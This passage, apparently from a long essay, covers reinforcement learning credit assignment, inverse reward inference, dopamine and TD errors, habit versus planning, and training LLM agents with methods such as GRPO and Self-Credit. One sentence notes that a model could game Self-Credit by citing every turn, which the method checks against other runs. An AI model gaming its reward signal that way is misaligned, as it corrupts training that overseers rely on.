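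The two views may be compatible. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Decision-Making and Goals* that all decisions rest on pleasure and displeasure but that the resulting intentions are real. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) combines a filter with values that change in memory. In its example, a woman's career plan gradually loses its appeal as old disappointments become more vivid, although she never deliberately reconsiders it.

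### Options

Reinforcement learning can represent an action that lasts more than one step as an option. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh defined an option as a policy together with the states in which it can start and a probability of stopping in each state. "Store the nut until winter" could be an option that starts when the squirrel has a nut in its paw and stops after it has dug up the nut and eaten it. With this option, the squirrel makes one decision instead of twenty-one. White shows that an option is equivalent to a task whose discount is 1 minus the probability of stopping.

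An option doesn't make later rewards more valuable. If following it gives an expected discounted reward R and takes k steps to reach state s′, its value is the average of

R + γᵏ v(s′)

For the squirrel, R is 10γ²⁰ and the value of the end state is 0, so the choice still flips at 0.891.

An option can change how often the agent reconsiders. If the hyperbolic writer chooses "write the report on Monday" ten days ahead, she writes on Monday if she has to follow the option to the end, but puts the report off as before if she can drop it whenever something else looks better. The framework allows both, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Sripada and Bratman. An option also has a policy for every state it may pass through, whereas Bratman's plans leave details open. Someone can intend to cook pasta on Saturday without having decided how much cheese to buy.

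## Finding which earlier action earned a reward

An agent that knows how much it values later rewards still has to work out which of its earlier actions earned them. In Minsky's chess example, winning a game may involve a million small decisions, but the player learns only at the end whether they were good enough. Minsky thought that giving each decision a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were largely independent. In chess they aren't, because a sacrifice can be brilliant or idiotic depending on the next move.

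Minsky agreed with Allen Newell that a player should break the game into subgoals and learn from each one. But someone has to choose the subgoals, and capturing the queen is a bad subgoal if the queen is bait. Minsky also described Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could learn at every move. It compared its quick evaluation of a position with the result of looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct the evaluation. Temporal-difference learning uses a similar comparison.

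### A corridor with a reward at the end

Suppose an agent walks through five rooms in a row and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. There is no discounting, so the correct value for every room is 1. The agent starts with a value of 0 for each room and corrects each value by moving it a fraction of the way towards a target. This fraction is the step size, η, which is 0.5 here.

A Monte Carlo learner waits until the run is over and uses the return as the target:

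V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [G_t − V(s_t)]

The return from every room is 1, so all five values go to 0.5 after one run.

A temporal-difference (TD) learner doesn't wait. Its target is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [R_{t+1} + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

The part in brackets is the TD error, which a later section compares with dopamine signals in the brain. On the first run, the error is 0 until the agent leaves room 5. It is then 1, so only room 5's value changes. On the second run, room 4's value moves halfway towards the 0.5 already learned for room 5.

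With eligibility traces, each TD error also updates the values of rooms the agent visited earlier. The agent keeps a trace for each room, adds 1 to it on each visit, and multiplies all the traces by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. It then changes every room's value by the step size times the TD error times the room's trace. With λ = 0.9, room 1 has a trace of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 when the reward arrives, so its value goes to 0.33.

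| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD without traces, one run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD without traces, two runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| TD with λ = 0.9, one run | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo, one run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TD learning without traces is called TD(0) because it is the same as setting λ to 0. It leaves room 1's value unchanged until the fifth run and takes nine runs to bring it to 0.5. Few squirrels would live long enough to learn this way from one buried nut a year. Without discounting, a squirrel would need twenty winters before "in the ground, 1 step" had any value, and that value would get halfway to the right one in the thirty-ninth winter.

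### Slow or noisy

The Monte Carlo learner looks better in the table only because the corridor has no randomness. Suppose a fair coin toss in each room adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 from it. The correct values stay the same, but the return from room 1 includes five coin tosses, while the TD(0) target includes one coin toss and an estimate for room 2. With a step size of 0.5, neither learner's value for room 1 settles. In the long run, it varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.3 for Monte Carlo and 0.9 for TD(0). A smaller step size would reduce the noise but slow both learners down.

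TD learning has a bigger advantage when different paths lead to the same place. Suppose a walker has crossed a bridge 100 times and found a reward of 1 on the far side 75 times. She then takes a new path to the bridge, crosses it and finds nothing. A Monte Carlo learner has only that return of 0 from which to estimate the new path's value. A TD learner instead updates the path's value towards 0.75, its estimate of the bridge's value from the earlier crossings.

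This is sensible only if the bridge is a complete state. If the new path soaks the walker's boots and she always slips on the bridge as a result, 0.75 is wrong. A TD learner that doesn't record wet boots will keep averaging wet and dry crossings, while a Monte Carlo learner will eventually learn that the path is bad.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence on the Markov property as one of four problems with the usual methods. Another is the noise in Monte Carlo returns. A third is that traces use time as the only measure of relevance. If someone falls ill after a five-course dinner, traces assign more blame to the dessert than to the oysters served first. Correcting this would take enough further dinners with dessert and no oysters. The fourth problem is that an agent learns only about the actions it took, not about those it could have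 taken instead.

### Learning what to do

The agent in the corridor has no choices to make. When there is a choice, it can learn a value for each action in each state. Q-learning does this with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is the value of the best next action, even if the agent is about to do something else. A closely related method, SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

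The difference matters for the walker beside the cliff if her random moves are her own exploration. SARSA accounts for her future random moves, so it values the short path at −0.725 and chooses the safe one. Q-learning chooses the short path, which it values at 10 because it assumes she will take the best action from now on. That suits a walker who is about to stop exploring, but one who continues to explore will keep falling off the cliff.

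Because Q-learning doesn't depend on what the agent does next, it can also learn from old data or from another agent's behaviour. Murphy warns that learning from such data can make the values unstable when the agent also uses a neural network and estimates values from other estimates. Q-learning doesn't by itself speed up the spread of a reward to earlier actions. In a corridor, the reward's effect moves back one room per run, as with TD(0), unless the agent stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly.

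A policy gradient method can do without values and adjust the policy directly. Suppose the squirrel buries its nut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number it can change. If θ is 0, it buries the nut half the time. The simplest method, REINFORCE, changes θ by

η × return × (the slope of log π(a) with respect to θ)

At θ = 0 the slope is 0.5 for burying and −0.5 for eating. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, burying the nut earns 10 and raises θ by 0.5. Eating it earns 1 and lowers θ by 0.05, so the squirrel becomes slightly more likely to eat the next nut, although eating is the worse choice. Each action happens half the time, so θ rises by 0.225 on average.

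We can remove this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. If the baseline is the squirrel's average return of 5.5, burying counts as 4.5 and eating as −4.5. Either action now moves θ in the right direction, raising it by 0.225, and the average change is the same as before. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average.

The squirrel makes only one decision. In a run with several decisions, basic REINFORCE multiplies the slope for every action by the same return, including actions that did not affect the return.

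### Long delays

How much a delay slows TD learning down depends on the step size. With a fixed step size of 0.5, TD(0) takes nine runs to bring the value of the first of five rooms halfway to the correct one, and 19 runs for the first of ten. But with a fixed step size, the noise in the values never dies away. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which make each value the average of its targets so far, the first of five rooms takes 57 runs to get halfway, and the first of ten more than 8,000.

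In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of TD updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay. In Monte Carlo learning, the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward makes noisier can also grow exponentially. They propose moving the reward closer to the action that earned it.

Suppose an agent passes a key early in each run and picks it up half the time. Much later it comes to a door, and gets a reward of 1 if the door opens. With the key, the door opens nine times in ten. Without the key, it still opens one time in ten, because somebody occasionally leaves the door unlocked.

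RUDDER trains a neural network on finished runs to predict the final return at every step. A good network predicts 0.5 at the start. The prediction rises to 0.9 if the agent takes the key and falls to 0.1 if it doesn't, and stays there until the agent tries the door. RUDDER turns each change in the prediction into a reward, so the agent immediately gets 0.4 for taking the key or −0.4 for leaving it. Together with the 0.5 at the start and a final correction at the door, these rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same.

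If the predictions are right, these rewards are just TD errors. RUDDER changes how the agent gets the predictions. The network takes the whole run as input and can connect the key to the door directly, whereas TD(0) has to pass the value back through every state in between.

In one test, an agent had to walk towards a bomb, with a small penalty at each step, for an even chance of a large reward at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo and TD with traces at every delay, but they had designed their artificial tests to bring out the other methods' weaknesses. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than their baseline in 32 and had a higher final score in 29. A result like 29 to 23 would not be unusual if the two were equally good. The gains were clearer on four games they chose for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that RUDDER's network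 takes extra time to train and can produce spurious rewards.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later versions of this idea. One spreads the return evenly over the run, much as Minsky's example gives each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. An even split can still help over many runs, because an action that appears mostly in good runs ends up with a higher average than one that appears mostly in bad runs.

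### Looking back from the outcome

The usual question is how likely the door is to open if the agent takes the key. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead ask how likely it is that the agent took the key, given that the door opened. That probability is 0.9. The agent takes the key in half of all runs, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the agent also hums in 30% of runs, whether or not the door opens, the ratio for humming is 1.

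Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that one can calculate an action's value by multiplying each later reward by this ratio and averaging over all runs, including those in which the agent did something else. The door opens in half of all runs, so taking the key is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Every successful run therefore improves the estimates for both actions. Rewards that the action didn't affect have a ratio of 1 and drop out of the calculation of the action's advantage.

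*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the ratio's distance from 1 as a sign of how much an action mattered, but the ratio also depends on how often the agent already takes that action. If the agent takes the key 99% of the time, the ratio for taking it is only about 1.01, although the key is just as useful for opening the door. The ratio measures how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The agent needs that comparison to improve its policy, but it doesn't show how much the outcome depended on the key.

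### One reward after a hundred steps

These problems have become more pressing since developers began training language models to search the web, write software and use other tools. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that such an agent typically takes from ten to more than a hundred turns, each made up of a model output and the environment's response. In one software engineering setup, the average run had about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the pieces of text the model reads and writes). Often the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end of the run.

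A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a policy gradient method that uses other runs as the baseline. The model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each run and divides by the standard deviation. If two runs out of eight succeed, every token the model wrote in those two runs gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. A run that failed because of one bad search therefore counts against all the good searches in it as well. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. (Whether a model trained on a reward comes to want it is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

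*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which also looks for states that occur in more than one run. According to *State2State* (2026), GiGPO compares the actions the agent took from the same state and adds the result to the advantage for the whole run. For example, if two runs reach the same kitchen and only the one that opens the fridge succeeds, opening the fridge gets extra credit.

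This works well on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran the methods with the same small model, GRPO succeeded on 75.8% of tasks and GiGPO on 85.5%. The paper's own method reached 90.1%.

But *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that GiGPO did worse than GRPO on web search. A likely reason is that two runs often return to the same kitchen but seldom to the same point in a long search.

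Tao and colleagues use TD errors instead, without needing any state to occur twice. After each tool use, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and calculates the probability of the correct answer. The gap d is roughly the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and a turn that changes the gap from d to d′ gets a credit of log(d/d′). Suppose a search reduces the gap from 4 to 2, the next search leaves it at 2, and opening a page reduces it to 1. The credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, which add up to log 4. The total stays the same however many useless searches come in between, so the agent can't earn more credit by adding steps.

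| Test | GRPO | GiGPO | TD credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, 1.5 billion parameters | 75.8 | 85.5 | – |
| Average of four search tests, 4 billion parameters | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| Average of four search tests, 30 billion parameters | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

The full method also gives each turn some of the credit for the next few turns, because a good search may help only once the agent opens a page. On one search test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 without turn-by-turn credit, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate look-ahead, and 28.9 with the longest look-ahead. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from loosely related later turns, which is the same trade-off as in the corridor. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference between 34.7 and 35.6 means little, but the drop to 28.9 is harder to attribute to chance.

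The method works only when the trainer knows the correct answer and that answer is short. Factors other than credit assignment also limit these agents. Another search agent of similar size, with different data and training, averaged 58.4 on the same four tests.

Other groups have revived older ideas. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) mentions a version of GRPO with eligibility traces for the tokens of a single answer. The hindsight ratio is harder to adapt because it requires the probability of an action given the outcome, and a language model's action can be almost any text. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) handles this by running the language model again with the outcome included and using the model's own probabilities.

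*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own citations to identify which turns mattered. When its transcript gets too long, the model writes a summary and cites the turns that gave it important evidence. In a successful run, cited turns get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the method also compares the citations with those from other runs of the same task. A turn gets the largest bonus if at least two successful runs and no failed run cite something similar, and it loses the bonus if a failed run also cites something similar. A turn that only failed runs cite gets a larger penalty.

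On a search test, this beat the best competing method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions.

### Means, ends and single cases

These methods show how an agent can come to value something that isn't useful in itself. The key is worth 0.9 to an agent that has learned about the door, even when the agent is in an empty room. They also show how an outcome can shape an action even though the two never occur together. A squirrel using TD learning doesn't need to remember the autumn when it eats the nut in winter. Eating the nut raises the value of the state just before it, which later raises the value of the state before that one, until burying a nut also has a high value.

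Methods that assign credit from the reward alone don't explain how a cook finds out why her cake didn't rise. If she opens the cupboard and sees that the baking powder is still sealed, she can identify the mistake after one cake because she already knows what baking powder does. Without that knowledge, the bad result would count equally against the flour, the oven and the song on the radio.

Agents often have only one run to learn from, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that chance could have made that run turn out differently. More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a doctor gives a tablet to every patient with a faint rash and to nobody else, but never records who had the rash. All her patients recover. Those with the rash might have died without the tablet, or the others might have died if they had taken it. Her records would be the same in both cases. Zhang proves that it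 can similarly be impossible to tell from a text history, an action and an outcome whether the action helped or did harm.

The direct solution is to return to exactly the same situation and try both actions. A programmer can sometimes do this by restoring a simulation, but the cook can't go back to before she baked her cake. She can imagine baking it again with the baking powder, and an agent with a good enough model of the world can similarly predict what a different action would have led to. But that prediction relies on causal knowledge already in the model, which the agent must have got some other way.

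A language model that cites its own important turns works more like the cook, since it judges a single run using what it has already learned. But its judgement is not yet reliable enough to use alone. Yin and colleagues found that checking the citations against other runs was important for models of every size they tested, particularly when the runs had failed.

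## Checking the model against behaviour and the brain

A complete description of an agent combines a state, a reward, a discount factor and some way of choosing actions, and any observation tests all of them together. If the description predicts that a squirrel will bury a nut and the squirrel eats it, any of these parts could be wrong. Even if the squirrel buries the nut, errors in two of the parts could have cancelled out.

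Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the main difficulty, which is that many rewards make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so no behaviour can rule it out.

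Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero, because all policies tie under it. But someone who only slightly prefers tea to coffee may still order tea every day, and using this method, we would infer that her preference is strong.

### Four explanations for a buried nut

Ng and Russell assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward into a policy, including its biases and mistakes. A squirrel that always buries its nut fits any of these combinations:

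| Reward for eating | Reward for burying | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, in winter | Maximizes the return with γ = 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | Buries the nut whatever the reward |
| 0 | 1, at once | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| 0 | −1, at once | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the squirrel for longer doesn't narrow down its possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, any reward is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

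The squirrel in the last row hates burying nuts and always does what it hates. People face a similar choice of explanations when a friend smokes every day. He may enjoy smoking more than he minds the risk, or he may want to stop but be bad at acting on it. Suppose that we have to choose for him, and that smoking and stopping each have an unknown reward between −1 and 1. He can lose as much as 2 if we choose wrongly. Tossing a coin limits his average loss to at most 1, and no other way of choosing has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem, that an agent that doesn't know the reward can't guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

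We can't reject the last three rows of the table as too complex, even though they look contrived. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and by that measure these rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. Every explanation has to produce the squirrel's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Given the policy, a few more lines are enough to build any of the three rows.

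A sensible explanation of human behaviour probably needs a longer program because it has to specify people's biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the program must be longer but don't prove it. They prove only that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the friend likes or hates smoking.

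Yet people often agree about what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. A modeller has to make such assumptions too, and should state them.

### Adding assumptions and changing the winter

Researchers commonly assume that the agent makes random mistakes, but fewer when the difference in value is larger. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of burying the nut equals the value of burying it minus the value of eating it. Let e be the reward for eating the nut now and w the reward for eating it in winter. If γ is 0.9 and winter is twenty steps away, burying has a value of 0.122w.

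A squirrel that buries 55.4% of its nuts has log odds of 0.22, so 0.122w − e = 0.22. Rewards of e = 1 and w = 10 satisfy this equation, but so do e = 0.03 and w = 2. Suppose we move the squirrel to a laboratory where winter comes after ten steps, and it buries 92.3% of its nuts. This gives a second equation, 0.349w − e = 2.48, and only e = 1 and w = 10 satisfy both.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a general class of noisy agents, observing an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

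The method still depends on its assumptions. If γ is 0.95, the same two percentages give e = 3.2 and w = 9.5. A third winter can show which discount factor is wrong. With winter forty steps away, the squirrel should bury 30% of its nuts if γ is 0.9, but only 12% if γ is 0.95. A correct prediction would be good evidence for the as-if description but little evidence about the mechanism. It also wouldn't rule out a squirrel with rewards of −1 and −10 that tends to choose the worse action, because that squirrel would bury exactly the same proportion as the modelled one in every winter.

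### Scores for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure of how much a goal helps to predict an agent's behaviour. It compares predictions from a noisy maximizer of the goal, whose noise is set to fit the agent as well as possible, against predictions from random choice. For a single choice between two actions, the score runs from 0 to 1 bit. A squirrel that always buries its nut scores 1, one that buries nine nuts in ten scores 0.53, and one that buries half scores 0.

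A squirrel that eats nine nuts in ten also scores 0.53 for the goal of burying, because avoiding a goal is as predictable as pursuing it. The score also depends on which goals the modeller considers. If these include "do whatever this squirrel does", any squirrel that always makes the same choice gets the maximum score. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing goals that already seem plausible.

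Tom Everitt and colleagues used a different measure for language models in 2025. They tested each model on the separate skills that a task required, estimated how well it could do the whole task, and compared that estimate with how well it actually did. Most of the models did worse than estimated. The comparison measures how fully a model used its abilities for a goal in its instructions, but not whether it had a goal of its own.

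### Dopamine and the TD error

Researchers have studied animals' brains to find out whether animals calculate TD errors. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single neurons in monkeys' midbrains that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals to other neurons. In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice.

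At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have come.

TD learning produces the same pattern. Suppose that the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on. The TD errors are then:

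| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 |
| After training, with juice | 1 | 0 |
| After training, without juice | 1 | −1 |

This is good evidence for a claim about mechanism. A neuron that only detected juice would have kept responding to it, and its firing would not have slowed when the juice failed to come. The recordings don't show that the neurons' activity causes learning, but Schultz and colleagues also cite experiments in which drugs that block dopamine receptors made animals slower to learn to press a bar for food.

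The model doesn't match the neurons perfectly, because they also respond to new stimuli, usually for only a few presentations. To predict when the juice will arrive, Schultz and colleagues' model needs a separate signal for every moment after the light. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

### Learning backwards from the reward

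Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water, and also gets thirty drops without a tone. Sugar follows the tone 100% of the time, but only 25% of the drops come after a tone. A TD learner learns what tends to follow the tone. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that mice instead learn what tended to come before the sugar. The mouse can then use Bayes' rule to work out how often sugar follows the tone. There were four times as many drops as tones, so the answer is 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 100%.

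In their theory, dopamine signals whether an event is one whose cause the animal should learn. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that receives signals from dopamine neurons, and ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions. Four of them were:

| Test | TD prediction for the dopamine response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to the laboratory get sugar at random times | The response to sugar shrinks as they come to expect it | It grew in every mouse |
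| The delay from tone to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone shrinks | No significant change |
| The sugar stops coming | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking in anticipation | It outlasted the licking |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | The response to the second tone is negative | It was positive but weaker than usual |

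The result with random sugar is especially hard for TD learning to explain, because a completely unexpected reward should produce the largest error. The mice licked up the sugar quickly from the first drop, so the result wasn't simply due to them being slow to discover that it tastes good.

Some of the other predictions depend on what the TD learner's state records. Jeong and colleagues predict a negative response to the second tone because they assume that each tone restarts the learner's wait. A learner whose state recorded both tones would expect two drops of sugar and should respond positively to the second tone. The test therefore counts against one assumption about the state, not against TD learning in general.

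Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment in which extra rewards weakened what animals had learned about a cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes the results from the other side of the dispute. Some of the extra rewards followed a different cue and others followed no cue. In both cases, a smaller share of all rewards followed the original cue, so learning that looks back from rewards to cues should weaken the association equally. But rewards without a cue weakened it more. TD learning can explain this if the learner also learns a value for the time between cues. Rewards without a cue raise that value, so the original cue adds less to it.

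*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as the same thing. If so, a reward after the second cue still supports the association with the first. This could be true, but the theory needs it as an extra assumption to fit the result. One could test it by making the two cues much easier to tell apart, which should remove the difference between the two kinds of extra reward.

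### Timing

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* presents a different problem for TD learning. The amount animals learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so they learned no more in an hour with sixty rewards than in an hour with six. A TD learner with a fixed step size should learn more in the hour with sixty.

One could make the step size proportional to the time between rewards, but TD learning gives no reason to do so. This scaling follows from Bayes' rule if animals learn backwards from each reward. The finding is therefore evidence against the usual TD mechanism, although the animals still learned to expect rewards.

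*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* provides evidence on the other side. The experimenters stimulated neurons that send signals to dopamine neurons and measured the dopamine response. If the incoming signal represents value and stays at V, the TD error settles at γV − V. With γ = 0.9, the error is −1 for a V of 10 and −2 for a V of 20. Long stimulation did lower the dopamine response below its usual level, and faster stimulation lowered it further.

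This supports the claim that part of the brain can calculate something very like a TD error. But the experimenters supplied the signal, and the dispute with Jeong and colleagues is partly about which signals reach these neurons when an animal learns on its own, so both sets of results could be correct.

### Several discount factors in one brain

The simplest TD account gives an animal one discount factor. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020), a study of monkeys, describes two presumed dopamine neurons from different parts of the midbrain. A discount factor of 0.66 fitted one of them best, so a reward three steps away counted for 29% of its full value. The best factor for the other was 0, so it responded only to immediate rewards. These two neurons are just examples, but *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found a similar pattern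 across three regions of the striatum in rats. Dopamine signals in the lower region reflected rewards over the longest periods, and those in the upper outer region over the shortest.

In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice had different discount factors too. A neuron with a high factor in one task tended to have a high factor in another, which suggests that the factor belongs to the neuron and not just to the task.

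Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already combined exponential discounters to get hyperbolic choices, as Fedus and colleagues did later. The recordings make this a plausible explanation for the preference reversals described earlier. To confirm it, an experimenter would need to change the balance between the neurons and see whether the animal's choices changed as predicted. The recordings also make it risky to infer a single discount factor from an animal's choices and look for it in the brain.

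### Habit and planning

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task to separate two kinds of reinforcement learning in people, model-based planning and model-free learning. Many researchers take model-free learning as a model of habit.

The task resembles a choice between two trains. Train A goes to the coast 70% of the time and to the hills the other 30%, and train B does the opposite. At either place, the traveller chooses between two boxes that may contain money. The chance of finding money in each box changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

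Suppose she takes train A, ends up in the hills by chance and finds money. A model-free learner is now more likely to take train A again, because it led to a reward. A planner is more likely to take train B, which usually goes to the hills. If the best box in the hills pays 80% of the time and the best one on the coast 40%, train B has a 68% chance of leading to money and train A only 52%.

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both model-free and model-based influences. Brain scans showed the same mixture, in about the same proportions, in the ventral striatum, where many researchers had expected a purely model-free signal. This supports some kind of reinforcement learning mechanism but counts against the simple view that the ventral striatum handles only habit.

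The proportions aren't necessarily fixed traits of the people. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning earned people little extra in the original task, and that a later version rewards it more. Someone who seldom planned in the original may have decided planning wasn't worth the effort.

The evidence for habit is also disputed, because a traveller who plans in whole sequences, such as "train A, then the left-hand box", can look like a model-free learner. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports a version of the task that separates the two possibilities, and finds that people use both model-free learning and action sequences.

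### Working memory or reinforcement learning?

Explaining some simpler tasks may not require either kind of reinforcement learning. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven data sets from 594 people. In the main task, people repeatedly saw a set of two to six pictures and had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. They learned sets of two almost at once but needed many more attempts for sets of six. Earlier models explained this by combining working memory, which is fast but can hold only a few items, with slow model-free learning.

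Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one she has tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures. In four of the five data sets that went up to six pictures, they seemed to stop learning from failure when there were six. In two data sets, when people made mistakes late in learning with many pictures, they pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

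She found a better fit by replacing the model-free learner with a habit that doesn't depend on success or failure. Suppose each key starts with a strength of 1/3, the step size is 0.5, and a person presses a wrong key. A model-free learner moves that key's strength towards 0, to about 0.17, whereas the habit moves it towards 1, to about 0.67, because the person pressed it.

A habit like this can't learn the right keys by itself. But if working memory guides enough of the early choices, people press the right keys most, so the habit comes to favour them. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, the combination of habit and working memory behaved much like a reinforcement learner. An as-if description could therefore predict people's choices fairly well even if they never learned values from TD errors.

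*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also finds that habits get stronger through repetition alone. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examines a task in which people choose among four keys that give between 1 and 100 points. If a key valued at 80 gives 40 points, a learner with a step size of 0.5 would lower its value to 60. People instead seemed to lower it to 40, as if they remembered only the last result. But the values of the keys they didn't choose changed gradually, so even this task shows some slow learning.

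*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* is harder to reconcile with Collins's account. It discusses evidence that people credit rewards to details they know are irrelevant, such as the position of the option they chose. Someone relying on working memory should be able to ignore these details, and a habit that strengthens with every choice wouldn't depend on whether the choice was rewarded.

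Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out reinforcement learning in the brain. A model with all three processes fitted her data less well, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes. It's also possible that the brain learns values from rewards but that these values have little effect in experiments like hers. Her results are strong evidence against the standard model-free mechanism in this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about a squirrel that has to learn over several winters.

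At a debate summarized by Sensorimotor AI (2026), nearly all the speakers guessed that standard reinforcement learning explains only about 10 to 20% of biological behaviour. Adam Lowet, who was defending reinforcement learning, pointed out that the basal ganglia, the brain structure most closely associated with it, make up only 1.5% of the human brain by volume. This argument is weak because a small structure can affect a lot of behaviour. His better argument was that people aren't always practising a tennis serve and are sometimes just walking. Someone on a familiar walk may be learning nothing from rewards, so a theory of how she learns won't explain much of what she does. An as-if description could still predict that she will take the shorter path when it rains.

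## Whether the agent pursues its reward signal

Reward has two roles in reinforcement learning. It defines what the agent should maximize, because the return is a sum of rewards. It also changes the agent, because each update depends on the latest reward. The formal model uses the same number for both roles. If Q-learning meets the conditions for convergence, it ends with a policy that maximizes the number it learned from. This may not hold for a real squirrel. Suppose a sweet taste changes the squirrel's brain so that it tends to repeat whatever it just did. The taste then trains the squirrel, but the squirrel isn't necessarily seeking the taste. It might be seeking nuts, or have habits and no aim at all.

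The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes a "puzzle of reward" in *Evidentialism about Reward*. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, and it should also be what people are ultimately trying to get. A reward for sugar would be simple enough, but few people would say that sugar is what they are ultimately trying to get.

### Where an animal's rewards come from

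The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows the environment sending the agent a reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's rewards always come from inside it.

They define the best reward function for a given kind of learner as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

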